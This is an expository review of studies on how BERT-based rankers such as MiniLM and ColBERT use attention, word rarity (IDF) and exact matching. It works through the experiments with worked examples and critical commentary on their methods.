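If blocking a route in a trained ranker changes the results, that ranker uses the route, but ranking requires it only if no ranker can learn to do as well without it. Zhan and colleagues' masks, the bottleneck and Lu and colleagues' patching all test what a particular trained ranker relies on. Training a ranker with the route masked tests whether different weights could rank as well without it.

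These tests can produce different results for the same route. Four of Lu and colleagues' 13 Matching Heads are in the first four layers of MiniLM, and the attributions confirm that information passes between query and document there. Yet MiniLM scores only slightly lower on the MS MARCO tests when it is trained without attention between the two texts in those layers (second-last row of the table). The matching appears to move to later layers. The standard ranker therefore uses the early heads, but a ranker can learn to match words without them.

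If most of the attention between texts in one ranker runs from query tokens to document tokens, this may reflect how that ranker happened to learn. Schlatt and colleagues' ranker has no attention from query tokens to document tokens, yet it produces rankings of similar quality.

Some routes seem hard to replace. Vast and colleagues built on their masks to design a ranker, also called MICE, that processes the query and the document separately in its early layers. In the remaining layers, it keeps the document's vectors fixed and lets the query tokens attend to them. When they stopped query tokens from attending to each other in these layers, ranking quality collapsed. The result applies to this design, but it fits Lu and colleagues' finding that some heads spread information among the query tokens before [CLS] collects it.

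Because MICE's document vectors don't depend on the query, a search engine can compute them in advance. In a timing test on 128 long passages, MICE with stored vectors took 113 milliseconds, compared with 470 for a standard cross-encoder. In the MiniLM version, NDCG@10 (multiplied by 100) fell from 64.1 to 62.5 on the MS MARCO tests and rose from 44.0 to 49.7 on BEIR. The versions based on Ettin-32M scored slightly lower on both. Vast and colleagues conclude that findings about how information flows in BERT-like rankers may not hold for rankers based on ModernBERT, which need their own analysis.

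## Does attention follow inverse document frequency?

In MiniLM's late layers, [CLS] gets evidence of relevance mostly from the query's tokens. If it worked like BM25, which multiplies each match by the term's inverse document frequency (IDF), it would draw most on the rarest of those tokens. A ranker can only do this if its vectors encode some information about how rare each word is, so Choi and colleagues looked for this information before examining attention.

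### Rarity in BERT's vectors

Choi and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict each token's IDF from its vector z:

predicted IDF = w · z + b

The researchers calculated the true inverse document frequencies (IDFs) from 3.2 million MS MARCO documents but gave BERT only MS MARCO queries. For each test query, they then correlated the predicted IDFs of its tokens with the true ones.

The probe worked best on BERT's input embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.948 on GloVe, an older kind of word vector learned from counts over a whole corpus, and 0.783 on Word2Vec, which is learned from the words around each occurrence. It was only 0.036 on random vectors, so the probe can't have simply memorised which tokens are rare.

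BERT is trained to predict hidden words, and word frequency helps with those predictions. This may be why its embeddings encode how rare a word is.

The correlation falls from layer to layer. Choi and colleagues compared BERT, before any ranking training, with two versions of ColBERT. One version was fine-tuned in the usual way, and the other was trained with prefix-tuning, which adds learned vectors in front of the input.

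| Layer | BERT before ranking training | Fine-tuned ColBERT | Prefix-tuned ColBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.965 |
| 6 | 0.927 | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| 9 | 0.884 | 0.905 | 0.927 |
| 12 | 0.802 | 0.823 | 0.895 |

Choi and colleagues compare the decline to the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a signal can't add information about its source. The comparison is loose because the theorem covers information in any form, while a linear probe can detect only information encoded linearly. A layer could in principle make rarity easier for the probe to detect, so the decline doesn't follow from the theorem. It was observed in these models, and may partly reflect later vectors mixing in more of the surrounding words.

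Ranking training slows the decline, most of all in the prefix-tuned version, which is also the better ranker. With only three models, this is weak evidence that keeping IDF readable improves rankings. Choi and colleagues also tried to improve rankings by adding a training penalty that pushed the upper layers to keep IDF readable, but neither this nor their other simple methods worked. The researchers suggest that BERT may already hold enough information about IDF, and they caution that their results don't show that a ranker uses it.

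### How to measure whether a head favours rare words

For attention, Choi and colleagues took the weights that [CLS] gives to the query's tokens in the last layer and correlated them with the tokens' IDF, separately for each head. They used Pearson's r, which runs from −1 to 1:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is a token's IDF, yᵢ is its attention weight, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over the query. The table shows the calculation for the query "what is a violin", with invented IDF values and two invented heads.

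| Word | IDF | Weight in head A | Weight in head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| what | 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| is | 1 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| a | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| violin | 8 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| **r** | | **0.99** | **−0.99** |

The average IDF is 3, so the four words differ from it by −1, −2, −2 and 5. Head A's average weight is 0.25, and its weights differ from that by −0.15 three times and 0.45 once. Multiplying each word's two differences and adding the products gives 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 2.25 = 3. The squared differences add up to 34 for IDF and 0.27 for the weights, so r = 3 / √(34 × 0.27) = 0.99. The same steps give −0.99 for head B, which gives "violin" little weight.

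Most of this correlation comes from "violin", which supplies 2.25 of the 3 in the numerator and 25 of the 34 in the squared IDF differences. A head with the weights 0.05, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.60 gives "what" the least weight, although it is the rarest of the three common words, and still has an r of 0.92. In a short query with one rare word, r mostly depends on whether the head favours that word.

The correlation r also does not measure how strongly a head favours the rarest word. The weights 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.28 are almost equal, but their r is 0.99, the same as head A's, because they follow the same pattern.

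The bigger problem is that "violin" is also the only noun, the last word and the topic of the question. A head that attended to nouns would score as highly as one that attended to rare words. Averaging over many queries reduces the effect of chance, which is large here because unrelated numbers for four words give values of r with a standard deviation of about 0.58. But averaging doesn't separate rarity from the other properties that rare query words tend to share.

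### Two heads up, eight heads down

These are the average correlations for all 12 heads in the last layer.

| Head | BERT before ranking training | Fine-tuned ColBERT | Prefix-tuned ColBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.209 | −0.336 | 0.114 |
| 2 | −0.137 | −0.547 | −0.470 |
| 3 | −0.322 | −0.590 | −0.516 |
| 4 | −0.318 | −0.506 | −0.498 |
| 5 | −0.326 | −0.546 | −0.430 |
| 6 | 0.059 | 0.126 | 0.340 |
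| 7 | −0.343 | −0.550 | −0.445 |
| 8 | 0.078 | 0.440 | 0.531 |
| 9 | −0.278 | 0.513 | 0.501 |
| 10 | −0.351 | −0.469 | −0.524 |
| 11 | −0.252 | −0.552 | −0.350 |
| 12 | −0.051 | 0.136 | −0.154 |

Before ranking training, attention correlates negatively with IDF in ten of the twelve heads, and the other two correlations are close to zero. In fine-tuned ColBERT, eight heads have negative correlations, down to −0.590, and all eight give more attention to common words more consistently than before training. The claim that attention captures IDF is based on heads 8 and 9, which have correlations of 0.440 and 0.513.

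The average over the twelve heads is −0.20 before fine-tuning and −0.24 after it, so training on ranking did not shift [CLS]'s attention as a whole towards rare words. It made the heads differ more from one another, and most of them shifted away from rare words.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the negative heads may have roles that a formula like BM25 can't express. Some might pick out words such as "what" or "where", which indicate what kind of answer the query needs. Others might put weight on a common token only because no other token is more relevant to them. The correlations can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

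They conclude that three heads follow IDF, including head 6. That fits the prefix-tuned version better than the fine-tuned one, where head 6 has a correlation of only 0.126. Heads like these also occur outside rankers. Choi and colleagues cite *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019), which found a head in translation models that points to the least frequent tokens.

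The input was a query by itself, as it is when ColBERT encodes queries, so the experiment can't show whether any head favours rare words in a passage. [CLS] supplies only one of the query vectors that ColBERT compares with the document's, so even head 9 has a limited effect on the score. A cross-encoder, by contrast, computes the whole score from [CLS].

### Which query words does a cross-encoder read?

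Lu and colleagues' study of a MiniLM cross-encoder gives better evidence, because they chose attention heads by their effect on the model's score. Using path patching, they found four heads in layer 10 that carry evidence of matches from the query's tokens to [CLS]. In the earlier version of their paper, they report the correlation between each head's weights and IDF, as well as the average IDF of the query tokens, weighted by the attention they receive from that head.

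| Head | Correlation with IDF | Attention-weighted average IDF |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1 | 0.878 | 2.704 |
| 10.4 | 0.780 | 2.171 |
| 10.7 | 0.798 | 1.983 |
| 10.10 | 0.206 | 1.457 |

The published version gives only the average correlation, 0.67, which agrees with these four values.

Unlike r, the weighted average depends on how strongly a head favours a word. In the violin example, it is 6.0 for head A and 1.65 for head B, while the plain average is 3. The nearly equal weights that also had an r of 0.99 would give 3.2.

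Head 10.1 follows IDF most closely and also has the largest direct effect on the score. Lu and colleagues say the four heads divide up the query, with 10.1 attending to the rarest words, 10.4 and 10.7 to those in the middle and upper range, and 10.10 to the most common. The evidence for 10.10 is less clear. The earlier version explains the head's weak correlation by a negative association with IDF, but the correlation, 0.206, is positive. The head's weighted average, 1.457, is the lowest of the four, but without the plain average for the same queries, we can't tell whether it is below what equal weights would give.

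The two heads that spread information within the query, 8.10 and 9.11, also follow IDF, with correlations of 0.781 and 0.829. In the query "what is a violin", the vectors of "what" and "is" would receive part of the vector of "violin", including any evidence that "violin" matched a word in the document.

BM25 has no comparable exchange of information between terms, since it scores each term separately and adds up the scores. The exchange also makes the layer 10 weights harder to interpret. When [CLS] attends to "what" in layer 10, it may partly be receiving information about "violin", so a low weight on the rare word could understate how much the ranker relies on it.

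Lu and colleagues selected these six heads by tracing the effect of an added query term back through the network, and they don't report correlations with IDF for the rest of MiniLM's 144 heads. Choi and colleagues examined every head in one layer and found that most favour common words.

In Vast and colleagues' analysis of the same ranker, the ten heads with the highest attributions are mostly Matching Heads and include none of these six. Path patching to the score isolates a head's direct effect, while the attributions cover its total contribution on ordinary passages. Still, it would be a mistake to treat the heads that follow IDF as the main part of the ranker.

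### Changing how rare a word appears

A correlation can't show that a ranker uses rarity, so Lu and colleagues changed a word's rarity as encoded in MiniLM's embeddings and checked whether the score changed.

They first had to find where the embeddings record it. MiniLM's embedding matrix W has one row for each of its 30,522 tokens. As Vast and colleagues did with attention heads, they used singular value decomposition, which here gives a sum of patterns ordered from the strongest to the weakest:

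W = σ₀u₀v₀ᵀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + …

In the strongest pattern, v₀ is a direction that all tokens share, u₀ contains one number per token, and σ₀ is the pattern's overall strength. A token's vector extends along v₀ by σ₀ times the token's number in u₀. If σ₀ is 100, the vector for "a", with the number 0.012, extends 1.2 units, and the vector for "violin", with 0.004, extends 0.4 units.

u₀ has a correlation of −0.71 with IDF in MS MARCO, so common words tend to extend further along v₀ than rare ones. It accounts for about half of the variation in IDF. Choi and colleagues' probe reached a correlation of 0.97, but it could combine all the components of BERT's vectors and was trained on the true IDF values. The decomposition uses no information about IDF, which makes it more striking that the strongest pattern in the matrix is related to rarity.

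Lu and colleagues built two artificial documents for each query. For "computer science department number", one document was "computer computer computer" and the other "science science science". They then multiplied only the number for "computer" in u₀ by increasing factors, up to 40. Edits that made "computer" look rarer raised the score of the "computer" document more than that of the "science" document. Edits that made it look more common had the opposite effect. In both cases, the trend reversed slightly over part of the range.

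In the published version, Lu and colleagues also measured attention. The attention weight from [CLS] to "computer" in head 10.1 rose as the word appeared rarer and fell as it appeared more common. They interpret this to mean that the edit changes the attention weight, which in turn changes the score.

The experiment supports the two ends of this chain better than it supports head 10.1's role in linking them. Because the edit changes "computer" in both the query and the document, it could also change how strongly the Matching Heads connect the two copies. That could raise the score even if head 10.1 played no part. A direct test would make the same edit while holding head 10.1's attention weights at their original values.

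Lu and colleagues offer some evidence that matching and rarity are separate. The correlation between a token's number in u₀ and its attention in the Matching Heads averages only 0.143, and patching from the Matching Heads into the query vectors of the layer 10 heads barely changed the score. But patching the key vectors would have been more informative. The query vector that matters in those heads belongs to [CLS] and affects which key vectors [CLS] attends to, while information about the rarity of "computer" would enter through that word's own key vector.

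The size of the edits is also a concern, because a factor of 40 probably takes most words well outside the range of values that occurred in MiniLM's training. BERT models rescale each token's vector right after the input stage, so a very large change in one direction shrinks everything else in the vector, including the parts that distinguish one word from another.

In the same paper, Lu and colleagues inserted offensive words into documents and picked out 17,537 cases where this had raised the relevance score. They then edited the embeddings to make the offensive words count for less. In 80.4 per cent of these cases, the document with the offensive word now ranked below the clean one. Overall ranking quality fell little, with NDCG down only 1.4 per cent even at an editing factor of −1,200. But an edit that large may have made the word unrecognisable rather than common, and either would stop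 it from raising the score.

They also tried using IDF to improve a ranker. Before fine-tuning MiniLM on a collection of nutrition documents, they edited its embeddings to match the words' IDF in that collection. Over three training runs, this version gave the best NDCG@1, which measures only the top result. The finding is preliminary but more promising than Choi and colleagues' unsuccessful penalties. One difference is that the penalties pushed upper layers to retain IDF, while these edits updated IDF values that might be wrong for the new collection.

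### Can matches and rarity reproduce the score?

If MiniLM computes something like BM25, a simple formula built from matches and rarity should come close to its scores. Lu and colleagues tested this with a linear regression. For each query token i, they calculated a rarity value Rᵢ, which is its number in u₀ with the sign reversed, and a matching score Mᵢ, which adds up the attention it gives to the document's tokens in the 13 Matching Heads. They treat Mᵢ as a soft term frequency, a count of matches that also gives some credit to words of similar meaning. Leaving aside a constant, the formula is

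predicted score = Σᵢ (aᵢRᵢ + bᵢMᵢ + cᵢRᵢMᵢ)

The regression chooses the coefficients that bring the predictions closest to MiniLM's own scores. The product RᵢMᵢ corresponds to BM25's IDF × TF.

On MS MARCO queries of up to five tokens, the predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with MiniLM's scores on test data, compared with 0.42 for BM25 with its two constants tuned. Lu and colleagues then applied the method to 12 other collections, on subjects from finance to Covid-19. They took the ten documents that BM25 ranked highest for each query, which gave 278,194 query-document pairs, and fitted a separate regression for each query length.

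| Scoring method | Correlation with MiniLM's scores (median) | Rank correlation with MiniLM (median) | NDCG@10 (median) | NDCG@10 (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM cross-encoder | | | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| Regression on matches and rarity | 0.840 | 0.762 | 0.431 | 0.451 |
| BM25 | 0.457 | 0.464 | 0.500 | 0.527 |
| Regression on random features | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.356 | 0.350 |

The regression accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation in MiniLM's scores (0.84 squared), against 21 per cent for BM25. Random features give a result near zero, so fitting many coefficients isn't enough to produce this. But the regression ranks documents worse than BM25 does, even though its scores are much closer to those of MiniLM, the better model.

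One explanation is that MiniLM itself ranked these documents slightly worse than BM25, with a mean NDCG@10 of 0.510 against 0.527, so a perfect copy of MiniLM would also have lost to BM25. Lu and colleagues fitted the regression to MiniLM's scores, not to human judgements of relevance, so nothing in the fitting would correct MiniLM's mistakes. The choice of documents also matters, because a ranker that only reorders BM25's top ten can't bring up a good document that BM25 placed lower, which is a large part of what rerankers are for.

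The correlation partly explains why the regression also performs worse than MiniLM itself. It appears to pool many queries of the same length, but a ranking depends only on score differences between documents for the same query. Suppose MiniLM scores two documents 8 and 7 for one query, and two documents −3 and −4 for another. A formula that predicts 7 and 8, then −4 and −3, has a correlation of 0.98 with MiniLM but puts both pairs in the wrong order.

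The term aᵢRᵢ depends only on the query, so it's the same for every document and can't affect their order. It can still raise the regression's correlation by predicting which queries receive high scores overall. The rank correlation of 0.762 is therefore a better guide to how well the formula reproduces MiniLM's rankings. Lu and colleagues report a median p-value of 0.072 for it, above the usual threshold of 0.05, presumably because the lists are so short.

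The reconstruction shows that a large part of MiniLM's score depends on quantities that resemble term frequency and rarity. It's weaker evidence that the model combines them as BM25 does. BM25 treats every query term by the same rule, but the regression has separate coefficients for each position in the query, which gives it much more freedom to fit. Lu and colleagues also don't report how well the regression does without the product RᵢMᵢ. If it did equally well with matches and rarity added together, there would be much less reason to compare it with IDF × TF. The tests on new collections would be stronger evidence of generalisation if the researchers had reused the coefficients from MS MARCO instead of fitting new ones.

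### How can rare words and full stops both receive attention?

Zhan and colleagues found that attention in a cross-encoder goes heavily to full stops and other very common tokens. Lu and colleagues found heads in which [CLS] attention follows IDF closely. The findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the attention matrix.

| Study | Which token attends | Which tokens receive attention | Which heads | Result |
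|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | All tokens | The whole input | Averages for each layer | Separators and punctuation receive a large share |
| Choi and colleagues | [CLS] | A query without a document | All 12 in ColBERT's last layer | Two clearly favour rare words, eight favour common ones |
| Lu and colleagues | [CLS] | The query | Four in MiniLM's layer 10 | Average correlation with IDF of 0.67 |
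| Lu and colleagues | Query tokens | The query | 8.10 and 9.11 in MiniLM | Correlations of 0.78 and 0.83 |

With a query of 10 tokens, a passage of 164 and three special tokens, each head has 177 × 177 = 31,329 weights, and MiniLM's 144 heads have about 4.5 million. The four layer 10 heads have 40 weights from [CLS] to the query, and heads 8.10 and 9.11 have 200 weights within the query. An average over the whole input would look the same whether or not these 240 weights followed IDF.

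A single head can follow IDF among the query words and still give most of its attention to punctuation and separators. Suppose that in one head, [CLS] gives 0.6 of its attention to a full stop in the document, 0.2 to [SEP], and 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.14 to the words of "what is a violin". The full stop and [SEP] get 0.8 of the attention, but the weights on the query words are in the same proportions as head A's, so their correlation with IDF is still 0.99. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report how much of [CLS]'s attention falls outside the query words, so their correlations don't rule out this pattern.

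Heads may also switch between matching words and attending to special tokens from one token to the next. Vast and colleagues (2025) apply the no-op account to MonoBERT's heads. On this account, a head that matches words would attend to "violin" when the document contains that word, and to a special token when it doesn't.

For most heads, there is little conflict. The eight negative heads in fine-tuned ColBERT favour common words within the query, which is broadly what Zhan and colleagues found over the whole input. A few heads are exceptions, and they seem to matter more for the score than their number suggests.

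Kobayashi and colleagues found that rare words tend to have longer value vectors in BERT. Because a head multiplies these vectors by its attention weights, its output may follow IDF even if the weights don't.

It isn't clear whether rankers built on BERT Base and BERT Large attend to query tokens according to their rarity, as MiniLM does. Vast and colleagues looked in each layer for the direction that best separates relevant from irrelevant passages. In MiniLM, the separation improved with depth for the query, document and [CLS] vectors. In the other two rankers, only the [CLS] vectors showed this pattern consistently. MiniLM's query tokens therefore seem to contain information about relevance that [CLS] can use with little further processing, while those of the larger rankers may contain less of it.

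The 2025 experiments on MonoBERT support the same conclusion. When Vast and colleagues stopped [CLS] from attending to the query in every layer, NDCG@10 fell only from 0.81 to 0.79, which was not statistically significant. When they stopped it from attending to anything, the ranking was no better than a random order. [CLS] can apparently get most of the information needed for ranking from the document's tokens, so even if some of MonoBERT's heads attend more to rarer query words, its rankings don't depend much on that attention.

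## Do the rankings themselves depend on exact matches and rare words?

Blocking attention from [CLS] to the query barely changed MonoBERT's rankings, so attention that follows word rarity may have little effect on a ranker's output. Researchers can also test what rankings depend on without looking at attention, by changing the words of a passage or comparing a ranker's scores with word counts. If exact matches and rare words matter as much as the attention studies suggest, these tests should show it.

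### Removing one word at a time

Qiao and colleagues found that passages ranked just as well without their stopwords. They also tested regular words by removing one at random from the passage in each query-passage pair, using a sample of 100 MS MARCO queries, and comparing the scores before and after. They ran the same test on Conv-KNRM, an older neural ranker that compares short phrases.

BERT gave most query-passage pairs a score close to 0 or 1, and removing a word usually didn't change the score. But the score depended mostly on a few words in each passage, and removing one of them could lower it from 1 to almost 0. Conv-KNRM's scores depended more evenly on many words. Qiao and colleagues then picked out the most influential words by hand and gave three examples.

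| Query | Most influential words in BERT | Most influential words in Conv-KNRM |
|---|---|---|
| What is a macchiato coffee drink | macchiato, coffee | visible mark |
| What shows was Sinbad on | Sinbad | Cosby, Coach Walter |
| What is a PMI id | PMI | schedule a meeting |

All the influential words for BERT in these examples come from the query, as we would expect if heads like MiniLM's Matching Heads drive the score. Qiao and colleagues report a similar pattern among the other influential words, but they don't give a count. The test is weaker evidence about rarity, because they removed only regular words and so didn't measure the influence of "what" and "is".

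The scale of the scores may also exaggerate the contrast between a few decisive words and many irrelevant ones. The scores run from 0 to 1, so they are presumably probabilities, which hardly move when the raw score is very high or very low. Losing a word that adds 3 points to the raw score lowers the probability from 0.9997 to 0.993 in a passage with a raw score of 8, but from 0.73 to 0.12 in a passage with a raw score of 1.

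### Only the query words, or everything else

Rau and Kamps (2022), in *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?*, hid far more of each passage at once. They tested a BERT cross-encoder released by Nogueira and Cho on the 2020 queries from TREC, an annual public evaluation of search systems. For each query, the cross-encoder reranked 1,000 passages retrieved by BM25.

Rau and Kamps ran two tests without retraining the ranker. In one, they kept the query words in the passage and replaced every other word with [MASK], the token that stands for a hidden word in BERT's original training. In the other, they masked only the query words.

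| Ranker and input | NDCG@10 (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, full passage | 69.33 |
| Cross-encoder, query words masked | 49.89 |
| Cross-encoder, only query words left | 31.70 |
| BM25, full passage | 49.59 |

With exact matches masked, the cross-encoder ranks passages about as well as BM25 does on the full text, while BM25 could only order the masked passages at random. When only exact matches are left, the cross-encoder does much worse than BM25, which uses little else. Rau and Kamps conclude that the ranker doesn't make enough use of exact matches, which fits the gains that Boualili and colleagues reported from marking them. On a conference poster, Rau and Kamps add that soft matches are the stronger signal on their own.

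However, the two masks hide very different numbers of words. In a passage of 100 words with five query words, one mask hides 95 words and the other hides five. BERT's original training hid about 15 per cent of the words, so hiding 95 produces input much less like its training data than hiding five does. The low score of 31.70 may partly reflect this difference and so understate what exact matches contribute.

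Masking the query words also leaves traces of them. The query is still in the input, so BERT can often infer that a [MASK] in a passage about espresso and milk stands for "macchiato". Each occurrence of a query word leaves a [MASK], so the passage still shows how many there were. The 49.89 therefore doesn't measure soft matching alone.

Versions of the paper also conflict. In the version that Springer published, Rau and Kamps give the two results the other way round, with 49.89 for only query words and 31.70 for masked query words. Their conclusion changes too, and they claim that the ranker uses exact matches optimally. The April 2022 preprint and the poster both have the order shown in the table, and there appears to be no published correction.

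The preprint's order is more likely to be right, because the poster has the same order and includes a note beside the 31.70 that the mask covers almost the whole document. But the poster also contains an error, since its description of the second test fits the first. Until someone reruns the experiment, its results only weakly support any claim about which kind of match matters more.

The paper's comparison of full rankings is the same in both versions. On average, only 33 per cent of the cross-encoder's top ten passages were also in BM25's top ten. Based on the published percentages, about 3.3 of BM25's top ten passages stayed in the top ten, 4.5 moved to ranks 11–100, 1.9 to ranks 101–500, and 0.4 to the bottom half. A random order would have put five of them in the bottom half.

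The cross-encoder therefore seldom gives a low rank to a passage that BM25 ranks highly, but it often puts other passages at the top, many of them good choices. In its top ten, 60 per cent of the highly relevant passages and about three quarters of the non-relevant ones came from outside BM25's top ten. Rau and Kamps take the agreement with BM25 as a sign that exact matching is important to the cross-encoder. That agreement could also arise without exact matching, because passages that share many words with a query tend to be relevant in other ways too.

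### Which query words matter to ColBERT?

ColBERT makes this kind of test easier because its score is a sum with one part for each query token. Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2020), in *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT*, dropped one query word's part from the sum and compared the new ranking with the old one. They used 400 TREC queries with up to 1,000 BM25 candidates each, and a slightly simplified ColBERT that ranked almost as well as the original (MRR@10 of 0.343 against 0.349). They measured agreement with a rank correlation that gives more weight to the top of the list. A value close to 1 means dropping the word hardly changed the ranking.

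This measure had a correlation of −0.4 with IDF, so dropping a rare word generally disturbed the ranking more than dropping a common one. Formal and colleagues conclude that ColBERT implicitly captures IDF, though IDF accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation. Part of the correlation also arises because BERT often splits a rare word into several tokens, so dropping the word removes several parts of the sum at once.

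Above an IDF of about 8, the link becomes less direct. Formal and colleagues offer three possible reasons:

- ColBERT may have learned that some rare words are not important.
- Most of the candidates that BM25 fetches contain the rare word, so it does little to separate them.
- Another token in the query may carry the same meaning.

They found some evidence for the last reason in the query "the symptoms of shingles". The agreement between rankings was 0.94 without "the", 0.87 without "symptoms", 0.93 without "of" and 0.88 without "shingles". Dropping "shingles" therefore changed the ranking only a little more than dropping "of". In the candidate passages, the query's "of" mostly matched the word "shingles", so most of the evidence about shingles remained when they dropped the word itself.

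This agrees well with the attention evidence. Lu and colleagues found two heads in MiniLM that spread information from the rarer query words to the others. ColBERT must do something similar, because its "of" can acquire the meaning of "shingles" only through attention within the query. Because the other words then carry some of a rare word's information, dropping that word understates how much a ranker depends on it. Discussing the modest correlation in a blog post about the study, Formal and Clinchant (2020) add that IDF is an imperfect measure of importance, and that a trained ranker can correct it.

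Formal and colleagues also tested exact matching in ColBERT. For each query word, they took its average contribution to the score when the best match in the passage was the same word, and subtracted its average contribution when the best match was a different word. This difference had a correlation of 0.667 with IDF. For the words of the query "causes of left ventricular hypertrophy", the differences were, in order, 0.35, 0.11, 0.64, 1.14 and 1.62. An exact match for "hypertrophy" adds far more to the score than the best substitute does, but for "of" it makes little difference. Each figure is a sum over the word's tokens, which again favours rare words.

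BERT already showed this pattern before any training on ranking, but fine-tuning strengthened it for words with an IDF above 8. To explain this, Formal and colleagues collected each token's vectors from different passages and measured how closely the vectors' directions agreed. Rarer tokens had more consistent vectors, with a correlation of 0.77. Word splitting can't explain this result, because they measured single tokens. The vectors of common words changed more with context. In the query "when did family feud come out ?", the word "come" matched a word from outside the query in 97 per cent of cases, such as "july" or "released".

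A ranker can therefore favour exact matches of rare words without any attention head that detects rarity. If the vector for "hypertrophy" is nearly the same in every text, the query's copy and the passage's copy will be very similar, and ColBERT's scoring formula will give the passage a higher score. The finding confirms that the ranking depends on rare words but weakens the case that attention weights that follow IDF cause this.

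### Unfamiliar words and new collections

If a ranker learns from its training data which words are important, it may misjudge words that it seldom met there. Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2021), in *Match Your Words! A Study of Lexical Matching in Neural Information Retrieval*, tested this with a classical measure of how well a term separates relevant documents from the rest:

weight = ln [ p (1 − q) / (q (1 − p)) ]

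Here p is the share of relevant documents that contain the term, and q is the share of other documents that do. If "macchiato" occurs in 80 per cent of relevant documents and 1 per cent of the others, its weight is 6.0. The researchers then recalculated the weight, treating the system's own top 100 results as the relevant documents. If only 60 per cent of these contain "macchiato", the second weight is 5.0, and the difference of −1.0 means that the system retrieves documents containing the word too seldom.

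They applied this to systems that search a whole collection, not to rerankers. On 97 TREC queries, the average difference was 0.03 for ColBERT, −0.07 for TAS-B and −0.26 for a plain bi-encoder. Errors on important words can be larger than these averages. In a question about whether *Legionella pneumophila* causes pneumonia, the weight of "legionella" should have been 14.85. BM25's results gave 15.08, ColBERT's 13.65 and the bi-encoder's 10.63.

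All the neural systems underrated important words more when those words had appeared in fewer than ten of over 500,000 training queries. ColBERT's NDCG@10 was 0.38 lower on queries with one of these unfamiliar words than on queries with an important familiar word, while BM25's was 0.1 higher. However, the two sets contained only 37 and 55 queries. TAS-B also underrated the unfamiliar words, but its NDCG hardly changed, so misjudged importance may explain only part of ColBERT's drop.

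In two new collections, one on Covid-19 and one on finance, the same systems also underrated words that were at least five times as common as in MS MARCO. Formal and colleagues suggest that the systems had learned how important words are in MS MARCO specifically.

If these systems simply carried over IDF values from MS MARCO, they should overrate words that are rare there but common in medical papers. The observed error is the opposite, so too little training on those words seems a better explanation. The study didn't include cross-encoders, so it can't show whether the rarity values in MiniLM's embeddings cause similar errors. Lu and colleagues improved results on a nutrition collection by editing those values, which suggests that they might.

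### Does BERT follow the classical axioms?

The result that seems hardest to reconcile with a BM25-like ranker comes from *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics* (Câmara and Hauff, 2022), first published in 2020. Câmara and Hauff searched 3.2 million web documents for sets of two or three that met the conditions of each of nine retrieval axioms. They then counted how often DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, scored these documents as the axiom requires, and compared the results with those of query likelihood, a classical method based on word counts.

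| Axiom | Query likelihood | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| More occurrences of a query term raise the score | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Each further occurrence adds less | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Rarer query terms count for more | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Extra words from outside the query lower the score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repeating the whole document doesn't lower the score | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Query terms that stand closer together raise the score | 0.39 | 0.41 |
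| Three axioms on words of similar meaning | 0.49 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.51 |

Choosing an order at random would give about 0.5. For repeated documents, the paper's text gives 6 per cent and its table gives 0.00, but by either figure DistilBERT almost always breaks that axiom. Yet DistilBERT was clearly the better ranker, with an NDCG of 0.363 against 0.263. Câmara and Hauff conclude that the existing axioms are not suitable for analysing BERT. They say in one place that BERT follows none of the nine axioms, and in another that it doesn't follow most of them. The weaker claim fits the results better, because 0.61 over almost 120,000 document pairs is a slight but real tendency.

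The score of 0.51 for rare terms need not contradict the IDF findings, because the test compared real documents, which can also differ in quality. For "chair yoga", the test might pair a page that has "yoga" three times and "chair" once with a page of similar length that has the counts reversed. If the first is an advertisement and the second a useful guide, a good ranker would break the axiom by preferring the guide. When Lu and colleagues changed the rarity of a word in MiniLM's embeddings, they kept the documents the same, so differences between documents could not hide the effect.

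Human relevance judgements often broke the axioms too. Among pairs that included a relevant document, the judgements agreed with the closeness axiom in only 18 per cent of cases. They agreed with the rarity axiom in 82 per cent, but there were only 11 such pairs.

Lu and colleagues argue that the problem is how researchers have applied the axioms, not the axioms themselves. They say a BERT ranker combines several of these rules, while Câmara and Hauff tested each one separately. A page with more occurrences of "yoga" may still rank lower because it does worse on another rule. Lu and colleagues propose testing axioms in combination but haven't done so.

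Their reply is plausible for pairs of real documents, which differ in many ways, but it doesn't cover every violation. The documents in each of Van Marken and Petcu's pairs differed only by one added word, yet adding a query term sometimes lowered TAS-B's score, which other axioms can hardly explain. Formal and colleagues raise a different objection, that the axioms may not fully apply to reranking, where most candidates already contain the query's main words.

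### Can classical features predict a neural ranking?

*NEAT-IR* (Sukherman, Frenk and colleagues, 2026) combined 26 classical features rather than testing one rule at a time. The features include BM25, the share of query words found in the passage, and the position of the first match. Some summarise IDF over several words, such as the average IDF of the query and the total IDF of the matching words. The paper began as a course project and appeared at a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

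The researchers used 9,650 MS MARCO queries with five passages each and trained models to predict the scores and rankings of ColBERTv2, a later version of ColBERT. The features explained about 28 per cent of the variation in scores. The researchers report an NDCG@5 of 0.99 for the order of passages and conclude that classical signals can recover ColBERT's ranking almost completely.

This is doubtful because the same paper reports an average rank correlation within a query (Kendall's τ) of only 0.38. Kendall's τ is the share of passage pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so if there were no ties, about 31 per cent of pairs were in the wrong order. Sukherman and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra weight that NDCG gives to the top positions.

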